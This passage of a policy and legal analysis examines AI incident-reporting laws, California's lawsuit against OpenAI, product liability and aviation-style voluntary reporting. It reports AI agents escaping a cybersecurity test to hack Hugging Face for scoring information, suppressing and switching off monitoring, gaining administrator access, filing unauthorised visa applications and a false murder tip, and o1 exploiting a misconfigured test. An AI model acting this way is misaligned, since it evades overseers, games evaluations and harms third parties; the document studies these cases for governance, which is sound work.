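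Another option is to let an agency update the list. Governor Newsom's spokeswoman told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law's built-in review covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and produces only recommendations. In September Newsom ordered officials to advise on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recently reported ones, to the definition of a critical safety incident, but legislators would still have to pass the change. An agency with the power to amend the list could have done so within weeks of the August hearing, though it too would have been adding incidents after they had happened.

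Updating the list doesn't help with an incident the developer hasn't found, because SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers it. Philadelphia's police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline can speed up reporting once the company knows. In the case of the visa applications, Anthropic may have told the State Department within California's 15 days, but it would have missed New York's 72 hours.

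GovAI therefore recommends better ways to identify who runs an agent, and rules on which records developers must keep. Both would have helped RubyGems, whose staff could then have contacted OpenAI in May. Kitts and colleagues had only the public packages to work from, and no record of the agents' reasoning. California has a portal where the public can report incidents confidentially (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). Victims are well placed to use it, since Hugging Face and RubyGems were the first to notice the attacks on them. But under SB 53 the office must review reports from developers, while it only "may" review those from the public.

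GovAI calls for mandatory independent investigations of serious incidents. An investigator with legal powers would not have needed OpenAI's consent to examine what happened in May or the company's own conduct, which METR agreed not to examine. Of the proposed changes, this one would have added the most to what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face. But it can't reveal an incident that nobody has noticed.

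Protection for companies that report is the hardest reform to design. Hoefer points out that a candid report tells other developers what failed but can also be used against the company, as SeaWorld's records were. OpenAI's admission that it lost control more than 80 times soon appeared in the state's lawsuit, which probably makes other companies' lawyers more wary of candid reporting. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, or legal protection in return for early and candid reporting. Such a rule could stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence while leaving victims free to sue over the incident. A careless company might still escape some of the consequences by reporting promptly.

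All these repairs concern the developers of frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this is too narrow. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer with anything to report.

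### Objections to broad triggers

Broad reporting triggers could make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that turned up one case per 120 million transcripts. If a rule on near misses had applied to one transcript in 100,000, Anthropic alone would have had to file about 4,800 reports. That is half the number NHTSA expects each year from the whole car industry, and an agent's actions over many hours are harder to assess than a minor crash. Regulators could accept minor events in a monthly summary, as NHTSA does with less serious crashes, but someone would first have to decide which events are minor.

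Secrecy is a problem however broad the reporting trigger is. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, though from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with anonymous, combined data. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the legal definition, so the first summary could be almost empty, and readers might take this as good news. Publishing everything would also be dangerous. RubyGems took more than two months to fix the flaw that the agents tried to exploit, and a public report in May would have shown criminals where to look.

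Companies also object that vague triggers leave them unsure of their duties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and reasonable people can disagree about whether an event shows "materially increased" risk. The objection resembles the complaint that "excessive heat" is too vague to be a hazard under the general duty clause, except that a developer in doubt can file a report without changing its business.

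Overlapping rules are a better reason to complain. A developer might have to report the same incident within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and five days under the European code. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document that is at least as strict as its own.

### Washington's demands in October

The federal government began demanding incident reports after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Its leaders called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement included no details of enforcement or penalties. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force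 put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

The guidance that followed on 16 October was voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices, including notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident can meet this definition even if it causes no harm and happens entirely inside the company.

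This definition fits the incidents of 2026 better than any of the laws. It covers Hugging Face, the Australian portal and, if the researchers are right about who ran the agents, RubyGems. It probably also covers the visa applications and the murder tip, since its examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

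The definition also has gaps. It excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, and a company may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. A chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion would not count either, because it has not crossed any limit its operator set. The definition does not say what "significant" means, and the agencies leave a severity scale to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work, including new guidelines on responding to incidents and more sharing of information about them.

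### What the reporting duties achieved

The American laws did not clearly cover any of these incidents, and the EU's reporting duty covered the Hugging Face attack mainly through non-binding guidelines. The voluntary federal definition covers much more but has no legal force.

No incident described here is known to have come to light through a mandatory report. Hugging Face and RubyGems noticed they were under attack, outside researchers connected the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, and Anthropic searched its own records. California might hold confidential reports, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislative committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The slowest discoveries took about four months, and longer delays may emerge because companies are still searching old records.

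Companies did change their practices. Anthropic revised its evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Next Web reports that outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they test unreleased models without safeguards. OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems. Publicity probably contributed more to these changes than the reporting laws did, although the European investigation may also have had some effect.

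Reporting would take little staff time. If each of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control took 100 hours to write up, that would be about 8,000 hours, or four people working for a year. Searching for incidents takes more work, and a company that expects its reports to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to search less.

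## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the duty of reasonable care

A developer may be sued under older laws over an incident it did not have to report under an AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which a state official had said was below the reporting threshold of SB 53. Bonta relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which was written with AI in mind. He summarized the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

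### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks any other law. Courts use several tests of unfairness, and a common one weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue, but the Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone did.

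In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a company is safe from a claim of unfairness under this law if legislators have permitted its conduct, but not merely because they failed to prohibit it. The gap in SB 53 therefore does not protect OpenAI from such a claim.

A public nuisance harms health or interferes with the use of property, and affects a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Blocked roads and foul-smelling factories are classic examples. The usual remedy is abatement, in which a court orders those responsible to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

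Governments have tried to extend nuisance law to products, with mixed results. Ten California cities and counties won a case against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and a state appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2017. The court relied on evidence that the companies had known the paint was dangerous. In 2021, a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against four opioid manufacturers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions.

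OpenAI could argue that the attack hit one company and is over, so there is nothing left to abate. The state would probably answer that the nuisance is OpenAI's way of testing models, which continues. According to Barmann, the state fears that AI agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. A court would have to decide whether such a danger is a nuisance before most of the people it threatens have noticed anything.

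### What the state alleges

In a lawsuit whose claims have not been tested in court, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards while it trained and tested its models, although it kept them in the models it released. OpenAI allegedly told the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. The complaint also describes an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

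Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) writes that the company reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices. It also wants civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But judges can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302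 million against Johnson & Johnson for well over 200,000 violations in its misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Pointing to other laboratories is a weak legal defence, since a practice can be unfair even if the whole industry follows it, but it may help OpenAI argue that no better method of testing was available.

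The case has barely begun, and no judge seems to have ruled on any part of it. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

Other plaintiffs are using general law in the same way. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law group had already sued OpenAI over the attack in a California court. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT included claims of negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued five frontier developers, including OpenAI, under the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits will have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

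### How general can foreseeability be?

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". People who want broader AI rules often cite the same attack as evidence that AI failures are hard to predict, and the state also says in its complaint that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These statements are compatible. If a dog bites without warning, its owner can foresee that it will bite again without being able to predict when, and should keep it on a lead.

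OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, and some of its critics used the same word. Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states, which City & State PA (2026) quotes as condemning OpenAI's "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". The word was a slightly careless choice for officials who may later want to prove foreseeability, though an event can be foreseeable the first time it happens.

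The harder problem is how precisely OpenAI had to foresee the attack. Probably nobody predicted that hundreds of agents would coordinate through a message board and break into Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI scored a test. If the law required foresight in that much detail, almost no AI failure would be foreseeable. But everybody knows that AI might do some kind of damage, so if that general knowledge were enough, every AI failure would count as foreseeable.

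California courts usually choose something in between. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver crashed into a telephone booth beside a busy road in Los Angeles and injured the man inside, who said the door had jammed. The state's Supreme Court held that "the general character of the event or harm" must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. It let the case go to a jury, partly because a car had hit a booth at the same spot before.

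Courts sometimes describe the event more narrowly. In the English case *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A minute or two later, an unexpected chemical reaction threw the liquid over another worker. Everyone knew that something falling into the vat could splash people, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and found the employer not liable. A judge who described the accident as "burns from hot liquid" could have found the employer liable.

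The Hugging Face attack is most sensibly described as an agent escaping from a cybersecurity test and attacking somebody else's computers. OpenAI built a closed test environment to prevent this, so it must have considered the possibility. It also had a warning in 2024, when the computer its o1 model was supposed to hack in a test failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. It stayed within OpenAI's equipment and did no harm, but the incident showed that a model could bypass a test's intended limits to complete its task. This evidence, together with the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May 2026, makes the state's case on foreseeability fairly strong.

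Some arithmetic also favours the broader description. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that carelessness could be judged by comparing the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent could escape a test environment by 50 different routes, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that an escape would cause $50 million of damage. Better monitoring costs $1 million. For any single route, *P* × *L* is only $50,000, which would not justify that cost. But if the routes are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, and the expected loss is about $2.4 million. Monitoring is worthwhile because it can catch an escape by any route, including one that nobody has thought of. A developer can therefore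 fail to take reasonable care against a failure mode it never listed, as long as it could have estimated the danger from the whole group.

Judges and jurors may still overestimate how foreseeable an accident was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those who considered this before any flood thought it should, compared with 57% of those who knew that a flood had followed. Telling people to ignore the outcome made no significant difference. OpenAI could fairly object that the attack looks more predictable now than it did in June.

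The deception claim largely avoids this problem. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the promise was misleading whether or not anyone could have foreseen the attack. Deception is probably the state's safest argument, but winning on it would establish only that developers must tell the truth about their precautions.

### Duties of care written for AI developers

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given California a more specific duty. Developers of very large models would have had to take "reasonable care" to keep the models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mainly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in ways the bill listed, but a catch-all clause also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which developers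 thought close to a guarantee.

California's Civil Code already requires everyone to take ordinary care, so supporters could say that SB 1047 mostly restated existing law. The main addition was enforcement, because the Attorney General could have acted on an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt. To judge whether a developer had been careful, courts would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. Comparing developers with one another is fair to each company, but it can make them all look careful when they have overlooked the same hazard.

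New York's legislature passed a blunter rule in June 2025, a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A later deal with the governor removed the prohibition, and the final law relies instead on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

Neither ban would probably have stopped the Hugging Face attack. New York's definition of deployment left out training and evaluation, and SB 1047's ban on using a dangerous model had a similar exception for "reasonable evaluation". Legislators had good reason for these exceptions, since a developer has to run a model to find out how dangerous it is. But OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. SB 1047's general duty of care had no such exception, so a prosecutor would have had to rely on that duty and show that the test risked a catastrophe,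 rather than the much smaller harm that occurred.

Governor Newsom's main objection in his veto message was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, even if they did harmless work, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Unfair competition and nuisance law avoid that problem because they apply to any business, whatever the size of its model.

### The European defence of unknowable risk

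The European Union has dealt more directly with hazards that nobody could have known about. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, apart from free open-source software supplied outside a business. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

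Proving that an AI model is defective can be hard. According to an article in the National Law Review, plaintiffs in American cases often have to show that a safer design was feasible. Developers may respond that nobody can trace a chatbot's answer to a particular piece of programming, so there is no specific design to criticise. This argument is less useful under the European test, which is based on the safety people can expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a European court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

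Once the claimant has succeeded, the maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This "development risk defence" is strict, because a company can't rely on its own ignorance or on what its competitors knew. In a 1997 case about the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, as long as it was accessible. An adviser to the court cited research published only in Chinese in a regional Manchurian journal as something a European manufacturer could hardly have found.

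The defence also fails if the maker knew of a general danger but could not tell which items had it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period in question they had no test to identify it. An English judge, applying the older directive, ruled that the defence was unavailable because the risk was known. Other European courts need not follow an English judgment, but the same reasoning would hurt AI developers, who know that models sometimes give false or harmful answers even if they cannot predict which ones.

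Software updates narrow the defence further. A manufacturer lost control of a toaster once it was sold, so courts asked what was knowable on that day. Under the new directive, courts can also consider what became knowable while the maker still controlled the product, and a maker that can still update its software generally keeps control. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January, researchers discover in June that it worsens a certain illness, and it harms a user in September. The company could have claimed in January that nobody knew of the danger, but it probably can't by September. It may be liable for failing to supply a safety update as well as for supplying a faulty one.

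Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. Hugging Face could not use it, and it probably would not cover experimental agents that OpenAI had never put on the market. Member states can also keep stricter rules. Finland and Luxembourg had excluded the defence entirely under the old directive, so an injured person there could recover damages even if the hazard was a complete surprise.

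### What liability can achieve

Liability does not require a list of hazards, and it puts pressure on the people who know most about the danger. OpenAI's engineers know which safeguards they removed for a test, while an outside regulator usually does not. In the California case, liability has covered conduct that SB 53 probably did not. The EU's directive offers more protection against truly unforeseen hazards than American negligence law does, because the company has to prove that the hazard could not have been discovered.

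Another advantage of that European burden of proof is that a company gains nothing by not looking for risks, because the development risk defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. By contrast, SeaWorld's own incident reports helped OSHA prove its case.

Lawsuits are a poor way to find hazards early. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, using facts that Hugging Face and OpenAI had already mostly made public. His investigation did add the figure of 80 losses of control, and a court can order OpenAI to hand over more evidence, although a settlement could keep much of it private.

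Lawsuits are slow to change anything. Santa Clara County began its lead paint case in 2000, and the companies didn't agree to pay the $305 million settlement until 2019. If the danger is urgent, a judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the state would have to persuade the judge before a full trial. A private person normally has to be harmed before suing, but a state can sue over a threat to the public, so the usual objection that liability needs a victim is weaker here.

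Catastrophes are the biggest difficulty. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if spending $900 million would remove the danger. Insurance would not cover the difference. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

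The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took. The company would then pay for the danger while it still had money. The Hugging Face attack seems a natural case for such damages, but someone would have to estimate how close it came to a disaster, and estimates would probably differ by a factor of a thousand.

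Like other general duties, Bonta's rule about "proper safeguards" is vague. It does not specify how many people should watch a test or when to stop it. OpenAI could learn this only from a judgment years later, and in the meantime it might cancel useful safety tests because such tests led to the lawsuit. Nobody seems to have estimated how much safety testing would be lost this way. A court could reduce the loss by ordering specific changes, such as continuous monitoring and an automatic cut-off from the internet, which other developers could then copy.

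## Voluntary incident records: AI databases and the aviation model

A court can make a company hand over its records only after somebody has noticed a harm and sued. Voluntary reporting can start earlier, because people can report something odd without showing that it broke a rule. Mandatory reporting laws cover few AI developers and few kinds of incident, so much of the research on AI failures relies on two public databases compiled mostly from the news. Aviation has a much older voluntary system, in which pilots and other staff describe their own mistakes.

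### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions from anyone about an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, most contributors send in news articles they happen to have read, and human editors decide whether each describes a distinct incident. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people, and listed 1,460 incidents.

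The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is more automated. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models pick out the groups that describe harm or a plausible threat of it. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents, over six times as many as the AIID, but some are duplicates. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news months later, perhaps because of a lawsuit, may count as a new event.

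Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

The databases also miss many harms. Somebody has to detect a harm, realise that AI was involved, record it and tell others. The database must then pick up the story, which must fit its definition of an incident. If half of all harms got through each of these six stages, only one in 64 would end up in the database. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American teenager has a good chance of being included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has almost none, because each victim sees only a rejected application.

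### Testing three sets of rules against real incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AIID to look for signs that companies do what the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and NIST's voluntary risk management framework expect of them. They started with 1,365 incidents and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. Software then searched the reports for words suggesting that a company had followed each provision. For example, words about recalls or shutdowns counted as evidence that it had withdrawn a system.

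The software found no evidence of the AI Act's post-market monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents. Among incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, 82.9% showed no sign of a formal report. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, but in 92.2% of these the articles contained too little information to judge compliance. The most common good sign, found in 57.5% of cases, was that a company had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

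These figures do not measure how often companies broke the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses do not yet apply, and many of the incidents happened outside the EU. Journalists covering a wrongful arrest also have little reason to mention the software maker's monitoring plan. The researchers accept that missing evidence does not prove a violation, and they did not check the software's coding against legal experts' judgement.

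Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. The true share is probably higher, because faults that companies find and quietly fix rarely make the news.

Mumtaz and colleagues rely most on comparing these two groups. They rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the others. They warn that companies with good monitoring may also be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that they judged monitoring partly by how each incident was discovered. A company that discovers a fault through its own monitoring must have some monitoring. Much of the gap therefore follows from how they rated compliance.

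### From counts to trends

Even a complete count of incidents could not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous or just more common. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate the number of harmful events and the amount of exposure for each type of harm, and compare both across two periods. They call a harm "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. They do not classify a harm if the data are too poor.

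In the researchers' main example, American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to 33% of the total. The researchers classified the harm as mitigating, with a probability of 59%.

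The totals are probably far too high, because the researchers applied failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations to all conversations of this kind, on every company's chatbot. The downward trend is more believable, but it also comes from OpenAI's figures. The incident databases supplied only a minimum, far below the final estimate. The method also requires someone to name the harm first, and the paper acknowledges that it "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

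*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows another idea from epidemiology. Health officials often have to act on incomplete case counts, so they assign an outbreak to a broad phase instead of calculating an exact rate. The paper proposes six phases for AI harms, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

They tested the approach on driverless cars because they could check the results against California's mandatory collision reports. The monthly AIID counts barely followed the official ones, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two sources indicated the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch arises because the AIID also covers crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, but news-based counts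 are still clearly a poor substitute for mandatory reports.

Reading the reports was more useful than counting them. The researchers could use the AIID alone to identify Waymo's first recorded collision in California, Cruise's arrival in the state, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But this was an easy test because they already knew the history.

There is no official count of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Abraham and colleagues adjusted 296 recorded incidents for media attention and for the popularity of eight open-source deepfake programs. They concluded that the harm jumped in March 2022 and stayed high, although the raw count remained near zero until 2023. They linked the jump to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, so the estimated date of the rise may be a year too early because of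 the adjustments.

Publicity can also distort the record. In 2026 the AIID published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported the claim as the finding of a study. If contributors submit articles like the *Guardian*'s to the database, some of its records will reflect coverage that the AIID itself prompted.

### How aviation collects near misses

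On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

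The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Many people in the industry distrusted it, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, because the agency collecting their reports could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots, to take over. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

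Pilots who report their own mistakes get limited immunity. Under the rules in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a regulation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. To qualify, the pilot must have broken the rule unintentionally, sent the report within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

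Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of submission, and destroys the original. The FAA said in a circular on the programme that NASA had not breached confidentiality in more than 34 years.

The system began with about 400 reports a month and now usually receives more than 10,000. If a report describes a fixable danger, NASA can send an alert to whoever is responsible. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

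Many of the fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon, and set a date to correct them. NASA also says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. NASA is not a neutral judge of its own programme, but the replies about the airport and the charts came from the people responsible for them.

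NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. It issued 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and received 939 replies, a response rate of 42% (NASA, 2016). The response rate is a poor measure of success because recipients may have fixed a problem without replying, or replied without fixing it.

### Why the reports give no accident rate

The FAA warns against using ASRS reports to study trends. Nobody knows what share of incidents people report, and pilots who have broken a rule have an extra reason to report them. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that NASA does not verify the reports. Even experienced pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

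The number of reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Neither that drop nor the large increase since 1976 shows by itself that the safety of flying has changed because, as with side effects and car crashes, the counts alone cannot give a rate.

This weakness matters little when the aim is to find a new hazard. One report of a contradictory chart is enough to get the chart checked, even if nobody knows how many other pilots noticed the contradiction and did not report it.

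### What an AI version would need

The aviation model has been hard to copy. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim describe a similar system that NASA runs for American railways. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did not work.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener. These companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. AI incidents also involve many more kinds of people than aviation incidents do, from hospital staff to teenagers at home.

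The aviation model is also hard to apply to AI because AI engineers have no licence to lose. The FAA can easily offer pilots who report incidents some protection from licence suspension, but an engineer who reports a failure mainly risks being fired or sued by an employer. An AI incident reporting system would probably have to protect reporters from their employers as well as from the government. Companies would also want protection from lawsuits.

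Wei and Heim suggest separating incident reporting meant for learning from reporting that can lead to punishment, because people will not report their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Bills in Congress have proposed that NIST collect voluntary reports, which makes sense because NIST sets standards but does not regulate AI companies. The system should also accept reports of near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system limited to serious injuries would have missed nearly all of them.

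Most users would not think of writing to a government agency. In a European poll of people who had problems with a product, 81% told the shop or service provider and only 10% told an authority. An AI reporting system would therefore depend heavily on chatbot companies passing on their users' complaints.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Developers would have to report only a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could report others voluntarily. Keeping the mandatory set narrow is meant to avoid too many trivial reports. Agencies could update the criteria, and reports would go through existing channels where possible, so a report of an AI failure in an aircraft would go to ASRS.

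A narrow mandatory category is a hazard list, so under this plan most unlisted hazards would become known only through voluntary reports. The plan is sensible as long as the voluntary part gets enough staff and legal protection, but legislators may be tempted to pass the mandatory part and neglect the voluntary part. One easy improvement would be to copy the FDA, which, as Gailmard and colleagues describe, records whether a side effect was unexpected as well as how serious it was. Analysts could then read the unexpected AI incidents first.

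### Estimating what nobody has reported

Reports can also give a rough idea of how many surprises are still to come. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a database has *N* reports, and *f*₁ types of incident appear in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new type is

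*P*(new type) ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

If a database has 1,000 reports and 60 types that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new type is 60 / 1,000, or 6%. This works because a report taken out at random and treated as the next to arrive would look new only if no other report were of the same type, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 reports.

About six of the next 100 reports should be of new types. The estimate does not show how many unknown types exist, because the 6% could consist of a few fairly common types or thousands of very rare ones. It also does not show how harmful they are.

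The result depends heavily on how people classify and record the incidents. The table shows how the example changes with different choices.

| Change to the database | Types seen once | Reports | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Editors put 45 of the unusual incidents into existing categories | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Editors divide the categories by product, leaving 200 types with one report | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
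| Software enters 20 of the unusual incidents twice | 40 | 1,020 | 3.9% |
| Editors delete 400 duplicate reports of familiar types | 60 | 600 | 10% |

The estimate depends on how an editor categorizes the same incidents. It would be zero if every incident were filed under "AI harm" and 100% if each were treated as unique. The estimate is therefore most useful for tracking one database over time, with the same categories throughout.

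Reporting bias is harder to correct because the formula predicts the next report, which may be unlike the next incident. Suppose people report half of all incidents of familiar types but only 5% of incidents of unseen types, perhaps because nobody connects them with AI. If 6% of new reports are of unseen types, those types make up about 39% of actual incidents. Out of 100 incidents, the 39 of unseen types would produce about two reports, and the other 61 would produce about 30.

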